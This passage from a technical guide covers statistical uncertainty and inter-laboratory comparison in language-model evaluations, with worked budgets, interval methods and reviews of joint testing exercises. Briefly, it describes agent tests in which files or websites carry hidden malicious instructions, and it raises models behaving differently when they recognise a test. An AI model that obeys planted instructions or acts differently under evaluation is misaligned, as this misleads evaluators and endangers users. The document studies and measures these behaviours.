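| Grader (se; sp) | Type A | 0.74; 2.5 | −1.11; 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 25% |
| Serving | Type B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8% |
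| Combined | | | | 1.8 | 3.18 | |

The combined standard uncertainty is √3.18, or 1.78 points. With k = 2, the expanded uncertainty is 3.6 points, so the result is 90.0% ± 3.6 points, or 86.4% to 93.6%.

If the laboratory had treated all 6,000 replies as independent and ignored the other sources, it would have calculated an uncertainty of √(0.90 × 0.10 / 6,000), or 0.39 percentage points, which is less than a quarter of the combined value.

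A factor of 2 gives about 95% coverage only if the laboratory knows the contributions well enough. Five styles are few, and if they were the only source of uncertainty, k would have to be 2.8. The usual check is to calculate the effective degrees of freedom,

ν = u_c⁴ / Σ (contribution⁴ / its degrees of freedom).

The rewordings have 4 degrees of freedom (one less than the number of styles), and the other sources have several hundred or more. Together they give about 93 effective degrees of freedom (ν) and a coverage factor of k = 1.99, so using k = 2 is fine.

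The choice of items dominates the budget. The next table shows the effect of doubling each part of the test.

| Change | Replies from the system | Combined | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Six repeats instead of three | 12,000 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Ten rewordings instead of five | 12,000 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 800 items instead of 400 | 12,000 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1,800 human labels for the grader instead of 900 | 6,000 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

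Doubling the items reduces the uncertainty most. The reduction would be slightly larger if part of the rewording effect were specific to each item, because that part would also average out over more items. Labelling another 900 replies reduces the uncertainty about as much as doubling the rewordings, and it needs no further replies from the system under test.

The uncertainty budget also depends on which items the claim covers. If the claim covers only these 400 items, the first row no longer applies and the expanded uncertainty falls to 2.6 points. NIST would call that result benchmark accuracy rather than generalized accuracy.

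Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the repeats row, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In his example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12, and random sampling adds 1/6, which repeats can reduce. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4, and repeats cannot reduce it.

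### When the items are related

The figure for items assumes that the laboratory drew them independently. Many benchmarks instead have several questions about one text, or translations of the same question. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such groups:

SE² = SE_naive² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group, s is the score on a question, and s̄ is the mean score. If a model tends to pass or fail a whole group together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that including this sum raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages.

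Questions made from one template are also closely related. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school problems by changing details in a template. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the draw had ten variants from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were almost as wide in one case as in the other, and with ten templates they contained the target score only 51% of the time.

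Survey statisticians estimate this loss of precision with the design effect. For m questions per group with a correlation ρ between them, the standard deviation grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from pilot data, which gives a factor of 2.8 for ten variants per template, but the measured factor was 3.5. Most of the gap arose because the comparison test used a large part of the available templates, so its scores varied less than the formula assumes. When Qiu also took the sampling plan into account, the prediction was almost exact. A laboratory that generates reference items from templates should therefore count templates as well as items in its uncertainty budget.

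### Small tests and scores near 100%

The usual 95% interval for a pass rate is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this interval fails for small tests. If a model passes every question, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. If it passes nearly every question, the interval can extend beyond 100%.

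They recommend two alternatives for independent pass-or-fail questions. The Wilson interval contains every true pass rate compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each rate implies. The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating all pass rates as equally likely before the test, then updating on the results. After s passes in n questions, the pass rate has a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution. The calculations below are for a test of 20 questions.

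| Passes | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They don't give a minimum number of questions for using the usual formula safely, because it depends on the case. Their alternatives are just as easy to compute and do no worse on large tests.

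For verdicts with more than two grades, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives Bayesian intervals that a laboratory can calculate directly from the counts in each grade. These intervals would suit the graded labels the Korean team proposed in the multilingual exercise.

### Worst-case measures

Averaging several results partly cancels errors in opposite directions, but taking the worst result favours errors that lower the score. Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 90% in all five styles, and each style's measured score has an independent standard uncertainty of 1.5 points. The lowest of the five scores will average about 88.3%, even though no style is harder than the others.

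If a grader wrongly fails 4% of acceptable replies, independently each time, it will fail at least one of five acceptable replies to the same item 18% of the time. A perfect model would then have an average pass rate of 96% but would pass all five rewordings on only 82% of the items. The correction formula for the average pass rate does not correct the second figure, because it does not account for how the errors are distributed across items.

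An interval method made for averages can be unreliable for other measures. In Qiu's results, widening the intervals with the design effect brought coverage for single attempts close to 95%. For pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage reached only 85% and 76% on the tests with few templates. Passing every time is the same kind of measure with success and failure swapped, so a laboratory that reports a worst-case figure should test its interval method on simulated data with a known answer.

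### Replacements for the standard formula

In Monte Carlo propagation, a computer draws a random value for every input from its probability distribution and calculates the result. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method can handle strongly curved equations and lopsided distributions. JCGM treats it as the "gold standard" for checking the ordinary formula. If the two agree closely enough, the laboratory can keep using the formula. For the worst-case figure, the simulation would generate verdicts for each item, including the grader's mistakes, and take the worst result in every run.

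The bootstrap uses the observed data instead of assumed distributions. For the worked example, the laboratory would draw 400 items at random from its 400, allowing the same item to appear more than once, and keep all 15 replies to each chosen item together. It would recalculate the score and repeat the process, perhaps 10,000 times. Resampling single replies would wrongly treat all 6,000 as independent. The laboratory still has to add the uncertainty from the grader, the serving and the shared styles, because resampling items does not vary them.

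The bootstrap is unreliable for very small tests. If all 20 replies pass, every resample passes too, and the interval has zero width. Resampling whole groups also requires enough groups. In Qiu's experiments, nominal 95% intervals from this method covered the true value 85% of the time with ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, coverage was 53% when the tasks came from two projects and zero when they came from one. Using estimates of ρ from earlier tests worked better there, because they included information about differences between projects that the small test lacked.

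A Bayesian hierarchical model describes all the levels of the data together, such as replies within items and items within subject areas. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and free software from AISI for this kind of modelling. The analyst chooses a prior distribution for each unknown to express which values are plausible before the test, and the software combines it with the data.

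A hierarchical model uses partial pooling, in which the estimate for each group also uses data from the other groups. Suppose a language model passes about 90% of items in most subject areas but only 3 of 5 in one. If the spread between areas justifies giving the general 90% rate the weight of 20 items, the estimate for the small area is (18 + 3) / (20 + 5), or 84%, instead of 60%. If the language model had passed 300 of 500 items in that area, the estimate would be 61%, because the area's own data would outweigh the rest. The hierarchical model estimates the weight of the general rate from the data.

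The software estimates the answer by random sampling, which can give wrong results, so Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains of samples and check that the chains agree. They also advise simulating results from the priors before the analysis to see whether the assumptions produce sensible scores.

In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated scores were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the questions would give about 78%, mainly because most were reasoning questions, whereas HiBayES placed overall performance midway between the two subjects. The two overall figures are different measurands, and a laboratory should choose one before the test.

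Luettgau and colleagues also describe the conventional error bars as much narrower than theirs because they compare single standard errors with 95% intervals. Multiplying the conventional errors by 1.96 gives almost the same intervals as theirs for both subjects. The method should help more when data are scarce or uneven. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* supports this for a test of agents, where estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than with a bootstrap over groups. That comparison comes with the HiBayES software, so an independent one would be useful. Bowyer and colleagues did find in simulations that, for small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage.

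Under one rule in HiBayES, two models count as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule needs care because a model tested on ten questions has such a wide interval that many quite different models would count as equivalent to it.

### Bias of unknown size

The GUM procedure assumes that the laboratory has corrected for every significant systematic effect it knows about. An unrecognised effect still adds to the error but cannot appear in the budget. If the laboratory suspects an effect but has not measured it well, it can correct for the effect, widen the interval or narrow the claim.

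If reviewers find wrong established answers, the organisers can correct them and regrade the replies. If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen items and find no errors, up to about 3% of the answers in the set could still be wrong. Assuming that the system never gives one of those wrong answers, its true pass rate could be as high as the measured rate divided by 0.97, so the laboratory could raise the upper end of its interval from 93.6% to 96.5% and leave the lower end at 86.4%. If nobody has checked the answers, the laboratory can claim only to have measured agreement with the issued answers.

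If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the uncertainty is harder to estimate. Without a comparison with ordinary use, the laboratory has no sound basis for a number, and adding an arbitrary 5 points would wrongly suggest that it knows the size of the effect. It should instead limit its claim to prompts in the test format.

Laboratories can measure the grader's bias, but many don't. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for small tests, says the usual practice is either to report no uncertainty or to apply statistics directly to the grader's raw scores.

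### Doubts that an interval leaves out

Some critics will say that a single interval gives readers false confidence. "90.0 ± 3.6%" seems to account for everything that could be wrong, but it doesn't cover whether the test measures what the reader cares about. The BBQ bias test could have a perfect uncertainty budget and still measure reasoning more than bias. A careful budget might even make a poor test seem more trustworthy.

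The objection is correct that the interval omits doubts about validity. The interval describes how far the result may be from the measurand as defined, whereas validity concerns the choice of measurand. Nobody knows how to convert doubts about that choice into percentage points. Dropping the interval would not help, because a bare score omits both these doubts and the measurable ones. JCGM says that its guide "cannot substitute for critical thinking, intellectual honesty and professional skill".

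It remains unclear whether readers will use the interval properly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* raises the possibility that people would ignore even well-calculated uncertainty when they make decisions, and its software has not had a user study. Limits stated in an appendix are easily lost when someone quotes the score, so the main ones belong in the same sentence as the number. For the worked example, that sentence could read:

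"Between 5 and 9 October 2026, System X (version 2.3, filters on, served by Provider Y) gave acceptable answers to 90.0% of short factual questions in English under ordinary rewording, with an expanded uncertainty of 3.6 percentage points (k = 2, about 95% coverage). This uncertainty covers items, rewordings, repeats, grader and serving. It excludes errors in the established answers and any change in behaviour when the system recognises a test."

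## Comparing results between laboratories

A laboratory's uncertainty budget omits errors that nobody has noticed, such as a parser that misreads one correct answer in thirty. A second laboratory using its own software might get a higher score for the same model, which would suggest that at least one of the two budgets is incomplete. Metrologists routinely organise such comparisons. Government institutes have run several joint exercises on language models, but none seems to have had all the features of a full inter-laboratory comparison.

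### Three aims

Organisers may want to validate a method, test the laboratories that use it, or check that national measurement standards agree.

| | Method validation | Proficiency testing | Key comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far do results vary when competent laboratories follow this method? | Does this laboratory get acceptable results? | Do the standards of national institutes agree? |
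| Procedure | One written method for everyone | Usually each laboratory's routine method | Each institute's own equipment, under a common protocol |
| Main result | Repeatability and reproducibility of the method | A performance score for each laboratory | Each institute's deviation from a reference value |
| Rules | ISO 5725 | ISO/IEC 17043 for the organisers, ISO 13528 for the statistics | A protocol that an international committee approves |

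One exercise cannot easily serve all three aims. If inexperienced laboratories try a new method and their results scatter widely, the organisers cannot tell whether the method is unclear or the laboratories made mistakes. Organisers therefore normally validate the method with experienced laboratories first, then use its known reproducibility to judge other laboratories.

Key comparisons have the strictest procedure. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) traces them to 1889, when the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) reported how national copies of the metre and kilogram differed from the international prototypes. Today a committee appoints a pilot laboratory, which writes the protocol and prepares a travelling standard, an object that every institute measures. The pilot laboratory remeasures the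 object during the exercise to detect drift. Each institute reports its result with a full uncertainty budget. The pilot laboratory then calculates a reference value and each institute's deviation from it. The institutes check the first draft of the report before the committee reviews the second.

A check model could replace the travelling standard. Laboratories can copy its weights exactly and all test it in the same week, whereas a physical standard has to travel from one institute to the next.

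### Laboratory effects and repeat errors

ISO 5725 describes a single result with a simple model:

result = mean + laboratory effect + repeat error.

The laboratory effect stays the same each time a laboratory repeats the test, while the repeat error changes. If the two are independent, their variances add up to the reproducibility variance:

σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r².

Here σ_L is the standard deviation of the laboratory effects, and σ_r is the standard deviation of the repeat errors. In the following example, which uses invented scores, six laboratories each test the same check model twice.

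| Laboratory | Run 1 (%) | Run 2 (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| B | 78.9 | 78.3 | 78.6 |
| C | 77.1 | 77.7 | 77.4 |
| D | 78.0 | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| E | 74.3 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| F | 77.5 | 78.1 | 77.8 |

The variance of two runs is half the squared difference between them. Averaging this over the six laboratories gives a repeatability variance of 0.19 and a repeatability standard deviation of 0.4 points. The six laboratory means have a variance of 2.83, of which repeat errors account for 0.19 / 2, or 0.09, because each mean averages two runs. This leaves about 2.73 for the variance of the laboratory effects, so the reproducibility standard deviation is √(2.73 + 0.19), or 1.7 points. A laboratory that only reran its own test would see about a quarter of this spread.

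Laboratory E causes most of the spread in the results. Without E, the reproducibility standard deviation is 0.54 points, and two single results from different laboratories should differ by less than 1.5 points (2.8 × 0.54) in about 95% of cases. The organisers should leave E out only if they find a technical fault, such as a wrong token limit, because dropping every laboratory that disagreed with the rest would make any method look reproducible.

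The model assumes that a laboratory's effect is the same for every object it measures. Aoki, Leão and colleagues drop this assumption in *Data Analysis for Proficiency Testing* (2020). In their model, a laboratory's expected result is α + βx, where x is the true value, α is an additive bias and β is a multiplicative bias. They applied it to eight Brazilian laboratories that had measured the power of the same engine at several speeds.

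Grading errors can also cause both a constant and a proportional bias, because the raw pass rate is q = (1 − sp) + (se + sp − 1) × p, where p is the true pass rate and se and sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity. For instance, a parser that loses 4% of correct answers lowers the raw pass rate by 3.6 points for a model with a true pass rate of 90%, but by only 1.6 points for one with a true pass rate of 40%. Organisers cannot separate the constant bias from the proportional one with a single check model, so they need at least two with clearly different pass rates.

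### Scoring each laboratory

Organisers of proficiency tests often use a z-score,

z = (x − X) / σ_p,

where x is the laboratory's result, X the assigned value, and σ_p the standard deviation that the organisers consider acceptable. By the usual convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond −3 or 3 calls for action. If the organisers set σ_p at 1.0 point before the exercise and use the median of the six means, 77.9%, as the assigned value, E has a z-score of −3.9.

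Laboratory E would have passed if the organisers had used the mean (77.3%) and standard deviation (1.7 points) of the six results. Its z-score would have been −2.0, because including its low result reduces the mean and increases the standard deviation. With n laboratories, the absolute value of such a z-score cannot exceed (n − 1) / √n, which is 2.04 for six, so no result could have reached the threshold of 3.

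The z-score ignores the uncertainties that laboratories state for their results. The normalised error takes them into account:

E_n = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²),

where U₁ and U₂ are the expanded uncertainties of the two results (k = 2). The second result can also be a reference value. If E_n is between −1 and 1, the results agree within their stated uncertainties. Beyond that, at least one laboratory has probably made a mistake or understated its uncertainty. A laboratory can get a small E_n simply by stating a very large uncertainty, so organisers should calculate the z-score as well.

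The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, which is rarely true of two laboratories that use the same test items. Suppose two laboratories report 90.0% and 87.5% for the same system, both with the earlier worked budget and its expanded uncertainty of 3.6 points. If their errors are independent, E_n is 0.5, which indicates good agreement. If both used the same items, rewordings and grader calibration, those three rows of the budget affect both results equally and cannot explain the gap. Only repeats (0.2 points) and serving (0.5 points) remain, which gives each result an expanded uncertainty of 1.1 points and raises E_n to 1.6. Laboratories in a comparison should therefore report two uncertainties, one for the claim about μ and a smaller one that excludes whatever they share.

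Physical metrology raises the same question. Since 2007, BIPM has compared instruments that measure ozone in air with one of its own, whose reading it uses as the reference value. At the lower of two concentrations, all 30 of the latest results differ from the reference value by less than half their expanded uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties were realistic and independent, about a third of the results would differ by more than that. The uncertainties are probably either too large or partly shared, so unusually close agreement is also worth investigating.

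### The pilot of November 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) organised a small comparison before its first meeting. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They wanted to learn how to test jointly, so they accepted benchmarks that were probably too easy for new models. All three used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. Only the American institute ran a third benchmark, which covered 14 languages.

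On GSM8K, each institute gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but their scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that the causes were answer parsing and token limits. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

On SQuAD2.0, the institutes used different prompts to see how much the differences would affect the results. The F1 score in the table combines precision, the share of the model's words that belong to the established answer, and recall, the share of the established answer's words that the model gave.

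| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD2.0 (F1, %) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions, no step-by-step reasoning |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No worked examples, basic instructions, no step-by-step reasoning |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No worked examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

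The standard deviation between the three institutes on GSM8K fell from 3.4 to 0.9 points after the debugging. Three laboratories are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If laboratory effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true value is 1.8 to 21 points before the debugging and 0.5 to 5.5 points after it. These intervals overlap, so the scores alone are weak evidence that agreement improved. The logs are much better evidence because they showed what had gone wrong.

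The British score is still 1.4 to 1.6 points below the other two. Britain seems to have used different worked examples, which may explain the gap, but the institutes do not report testing this.

Whether the British and American results agree depends on the meaning of "±", which the network did not explain.

| Meaning of ± | Expanded uncertainties | E_n |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded uncertainty | 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.6 / √(0.6² + 0.5²) = 2.05 |
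| One standard error | 1.2 and 1.0 | 1.6 / √(1.2² + 1.0²) = 1.02 |

The first meaning implies a clear disagreement. The second meaning is more likely and implies a borderline case. For the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, the usual formula √(p × (1 − p) / 1,319) gives standard errors of 0.6 points for a score of 94.8% and 0.5 points for 96.4%.

Even so, 1.02 probably understates the disagreement. The formula treats the problems as a random sample, but the institutes presumably used the same ones. If this gave their errors a correlation of 0.5, for example, E_n would rise to 1.4. The remaining gap corresponds to about 21 problems. Examining the problems on which the institutes' verdicts differed would do more to explain the gap than any of these figures.

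On SQuAD2.0, the standard deviation between the institutes was 4.7 points, and E_n for Britain and the United States is above 9 with either meaning of "±". The two laboratories used different prompts and so measured different quantities, which means the disagreement is not a sign of a fault in either one. The experiment shows that the prompt can greatly affect the results, but not which part of it did, because the American institute changed the instructions, added step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time on tuning all at once.

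The institutes met every week during the pilot, and Singapore corrected its score after a joint review, so the comparison was not blind. This was sensible for a learning exercise, and the network published both scores. But teams that look for faults only until their results agree can miss errors they all share. The network suggested that laboratories could register their experiments in advance.

### Consensus values and shared errors

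According to Aoki and colleagues, the reference value in a proficiency test can come from either a reference laboratory or a consensus of the participants. No laboratory has a demonstrably better way of measuring the robustness of language models, so organisers will be tempted to use a consensus.

The simplest consensus value is the mean, but a single bad result can shift it. In the example with six laboratories, including laboratory E lowers the mean from 78.0% to 77.3%, but lowers the median only from 78.0% to 77.9%. ISO 13528 also describes robust averages that limit the influence of extreme results.

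A weighted mean gives each result a weight of 1 / u², where u is its standard uncertainty. This works well only if all the laboratories estimate u properly. In the worked budget, the full standard uncertainty was 1.78 points, but a laboratory that treated all 6,000 replies as independent would have stated 0.39. Its result would carry about 21 times the weight of one from a laboratory that used the full budget ((1.78 / 0.39)² ≈ 21). Until laboratories draw up their budgets in a comparable way, the unweighted median is safer.

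None of these averages helps when most of the laboratories make the same mistake. If the British institute in the pilot had used the same parser and token limit that Singapore used at first, two scores would have been near 90% and the American score would have been 96.4%. The American institute would have looked like the outlier and received the worst z-score against a consensus value, even though it was the only one that was right. If all three had shared the fault, nobody would have had a reason to read the logs.

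Laboratories are likely to share errors because many use the same free test software, the same public items and often the same language model as grader. If ten laboratories use the same parser, for example, their agreement is not independent evidence that it reads answers correctly. The organisers should therefore publish the software and grader used for each result, and check whether results cluster by either.

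Physicists guard against shared errors by measuring the same quantity in different ways. Salzenstein and colleagues describe a 2019 comparison of kilogram realisations in which some institutes used balances that relate weight to electrical quantities and others derived mass from a nearly perfect silicon crystal. The reference value from all the methods was 0.0188 mg below the mass unit that BIPM maintained with its working standards, a difference of 2.5 times the reference value's standard uncertainty. Comparing copies of one kilogram with each other could not have revealed an offset they all shared.

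For language models, a second route could be a file of scripted replies. The organisers would write 430 acceptable replies and 70 unacceptable ones, and include awkward formats, late refusals and correct answers that contain extra numbers. Laboratories would run the file through their parsers and graders as if it were model output. The organisers would know that the correct score is exactly 86%, so a laboratory that reported 83% would be wrong even if all the others reported 83% too. The file would not test prompting or serving, and its usefulness would depend on the organisers having labelled the replies correctly.

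### The exercise on agents

After the multilingual exercise, the network moved on to testing agents. It published the results on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the work in full in *International Joint Testing Exercise* and stress that they cared more about methods than scores.

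Singapore led the half of the exercise that concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools for actions such as sending an email. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, for example by posting text containing a password.

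Singapore ran two agents once in each language. People at the participating institutes then judged the whole record of each attempt, including the reasoning and every tool call, and two language models judged it separately. The human graders used sheets that omitted the models' verdicts, a change participants in the multilingual exercise had asked for.

In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, human graders judged that Model A behaved safely in 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B in 14–35%. The two model graders' verdicts differed from the human verdicts in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. The paper concludes that model graders cannot yet reliably replace people for this kind of work.

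One institute ran all the agents, so the software was the same for every language. But the graders differed, and usually a single institute judged all the replies in a language. If the Korean graders were stricter than the French ones, agents would seem less safe in Korean, and the design cannot distinguish this from a real difference in safety.

Several institutes reviewed or reported the English verdicts, which provides an unplanned check on whether their results agree. Model A's English pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian appendix, 59.5% in the Korean one and 60% in the French one. For Model B's handling of 25 harmless but risky requests, the figure is 28% in the Japanese appendix and 12% in the Australian one, a difference of four tasks. Seah and colleagues do not explain these gaps, but they mention that some graders forced a pass-or-fail verdict after a technical failure while others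 more readily chose "not applicable", which could produce such differences. A common rule for failed tool calls and a shared sample for all graders would have made the verdicts easier to compare.

The other half of the exercise was closer to an inter-laboratory comparison. The British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran two models with published weights, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench (40 tasks) and InterCode (79 tasks). They began with a common baseline (a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt) to make sure their set-ups were consistent. Each then varied different settings.

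Seah and colleagues do not appear to give the baseline score for each institute, so readers cannot calculate the spread between laboratories or rule out that part of a setting's apparent effect came from the institute that tested it. Assigning every setting to two institutes would have separated the effect of the setting from that of the institute.

In the combined analysis, the choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the success rate. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, partly because the agents found simple workarounds, such as running Python from the command line. According to the detailed results, temperature mattered only for Model E, whose average score on InterCode fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. However, the recommendations name Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats this. Somebody probably swapped the labels. Participants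 should catch such mistakes when they review a first draft.

Model E reached the original token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit to 5 million produced almost no more successes. The model was mostly repeating itself. In the pilot, however, token limits had helped to create a gap of several points. A limit affects the score only if it stops attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, so organisers have to check its effect for each combination of model and task.

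Faults in the test environment also lowered scores. The instructions for one InterCode task named the file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent needed a file from the internet that opened in an ordinary browser but not on the virtual machine, and both models failed all ten attempts. Comparing results between laboratories might expose the blocked download, because it would lower the score only where the machines have that restriction, but could not expose the wrong file name, which would lower the score in every laboratory.

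Seah and colleagues recommend trying settings on a few tasks first, setting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping, and checking that agents have everything they need to complete each task. They also advise tuning settings such as temperature for each model. Laboratories comparing results would then need a common tuning rule.

### A comparison in two rounds

The following design for measuring μ combines the practice of key comparisons with the lessons of the two exercises. Nobody has tried it, and the numbers are suggestions.

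| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Organiser | A pilot laboratory that publishes the protocol and the formulas in advance and deposits its own results under seal before it opens any others |
| Participants | At least ten laboratories, with at least four independently written test programs among them |
| Objects | Two check models with frozen, published weights and pass rates near 40% and 80%, and one file of scripted replies, all with checksums |
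| Items | The same 500 sealed questions for everyone |
| Runs | Two complete runs of each check model in each round, on different days |
| Round 1 | Laboratories receive the definition of μ and the questions, and choose their own rewordings, prompt, settings, software and grader |
| Round 2 | All laboratories follow the written reference method |
| Submission | Scores, full uncertainty budget, the smaller uncertainty without shared effects, and logs, all before anyone sees another result |
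| Analysis | Repeatability, reproducibility, z-scores and E_n for each round and check model |
| Investigation | Laboratories with deviating results, and some with typical ones, exchange logs and regrade each other's replies |
| Report | Original and corrected results side by side, with the cause of every correction |

Blind submission prevents laboratories from adjusting a result towards the others, even unconsciously. A laboratory that expects 78% will probably look hard for a fault after getting 74% and stop looking once it gets 77.5%. The organisers can enforce the rule by collecting a checksum of each result file before the deadline and the file itself afterwards. If they examine the logs of some typical laboratories as well as the outliers, they may find an error that the majority shares.

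The free round has to come first, because laboratories that had already read the reference method would probably imitate it. Suppose the standard deviation of the laboratory effects is 3.0 points in round 1 and 0.8 in round 2. The variance between laboratories then falls from 9.0 to 0.64, so fixing the method removes 93% of it. If the standard deviation stayed near 3 points, the written method would probably still leave an important choice to the laboratories.

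The organisers should also compare the average scores of the two rounds. If the average falls from 82% to 78% while the spread shrinks, the reference method may have a systematic error that the freer methods did not, such as unusually hard paraphrases. Another possible explanation is that the laboratories understood the definition of μ differently in round 1. Better agreement in round 2 would not be evidence for either explanation.

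Ten laboratories give only a rough estimate of the spread between laboratories. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, compared with 0.5 to 6.3 times for three laboratories. Extra runs in the same laboratories would hardly narrow the interval once the repeat errors are small.

Regrading helps to locate a fault. Suppose laboratory 1 reports 86.0% and laboratory 2 reports 82.5%, and each then grades the other's replies.

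| | Graded by laboratory 1 | Graded by laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that laboratory 1 collected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Replies that laboratory 2 collected | 85.5% | 82.5% |

The scores differ by 3.0 points between graders but by only 0.5 points between sets of replies. The two laboratories should therefore check their parsers and graders first, and they can use the scripted replies to find which of them is wrong.

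## Deciding whether a model meets a requirement

Someone has to set a required pass rate, and a rule for results close to it, before a measured pass rate and its uncertainty can show whether a product is good enough. Suppose a standard required a pass rate of at least 88% for factual answers under ordinary rewording (no such standard exists). The system in the worked budget scored 90.0% with a standard uncertainty of 1.8 percentage points, so its true pass rate could be above or below 88%.

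### Tolerance limits, acceptance limits and guard bands

JCGM 106 is a separate guide to such decisions. The tolerance limit is the lowest true value that the requirement permits, here 88%. The acceptance limit is the lowest measured value at which the laboratory accepts the model, and the guard band is the gap between the two limits. A decision rule, fixed before the test, states how the laboratory will take uncertainty into account.

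In a false acceptance, the laboratory passes a product whose true value is below the tolerance limit. In a false rejection, it fails a product that meets the requirement. JCGM calls the probabilities of these mistakes consumer's risk and producer's risk, after the people they usually harm. With AI, the people harmed by a false acceptance are often not the customers. For example, if an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants and it makes too many errors, the applicants suffer.

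The simplest rule, simple acceptance, has no guard band. A product that measures exactly 88% passes, with a 50% chance that its true value is too low. Raising the acceptance limit reduces this risk but makes false rejections more common. When the aim is to penalise, the guard band belongs on the other side of the limit. In one of JCGM's examples, police use radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more.

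The same product can pass under one decision rule and fail under another. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, therefore say that the laboratory and its customer should agree on the rule before the measurement. They also say that the recipient of the verdict specifies the rule and so takes the risk. This makes sense for a factory that has its own gauges calibrated, but a provider that pays for a test of its own product gains from a false acceptance, so it should not choose the rule. ILAC says that laboratories must follow any rule that legislation prescribes.

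### The verdict on the worked example

If little is known about the system beforehand and the distribution is roughly normal, JCGM's formula for a lower limit is

probability of meeting the requirement = Φ((y − T) / u),

where y is the measured value, T the tolerance limit, u the standard uncertainty, and Φ(z) the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Here z is (90.0 − 88) / 1.78, or 1.12, and Φ(1.12) is 87%. The chance that the true value falls short is therefore about 13%.

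If the rule allows a risk of at most 5%, the acceptance limit is 88 + 1.645 × 1.78, or 90.9%. The laboratory therefore does not accept the system, although the system's score is 2 points above the requirement. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body UKAS, includes a worked example of this type of rule. ILAC also lists a stricter guard band for a risk below 2.5%. It equals the full expanded uncertainty and would raise the acceptance limit to 91.6%.

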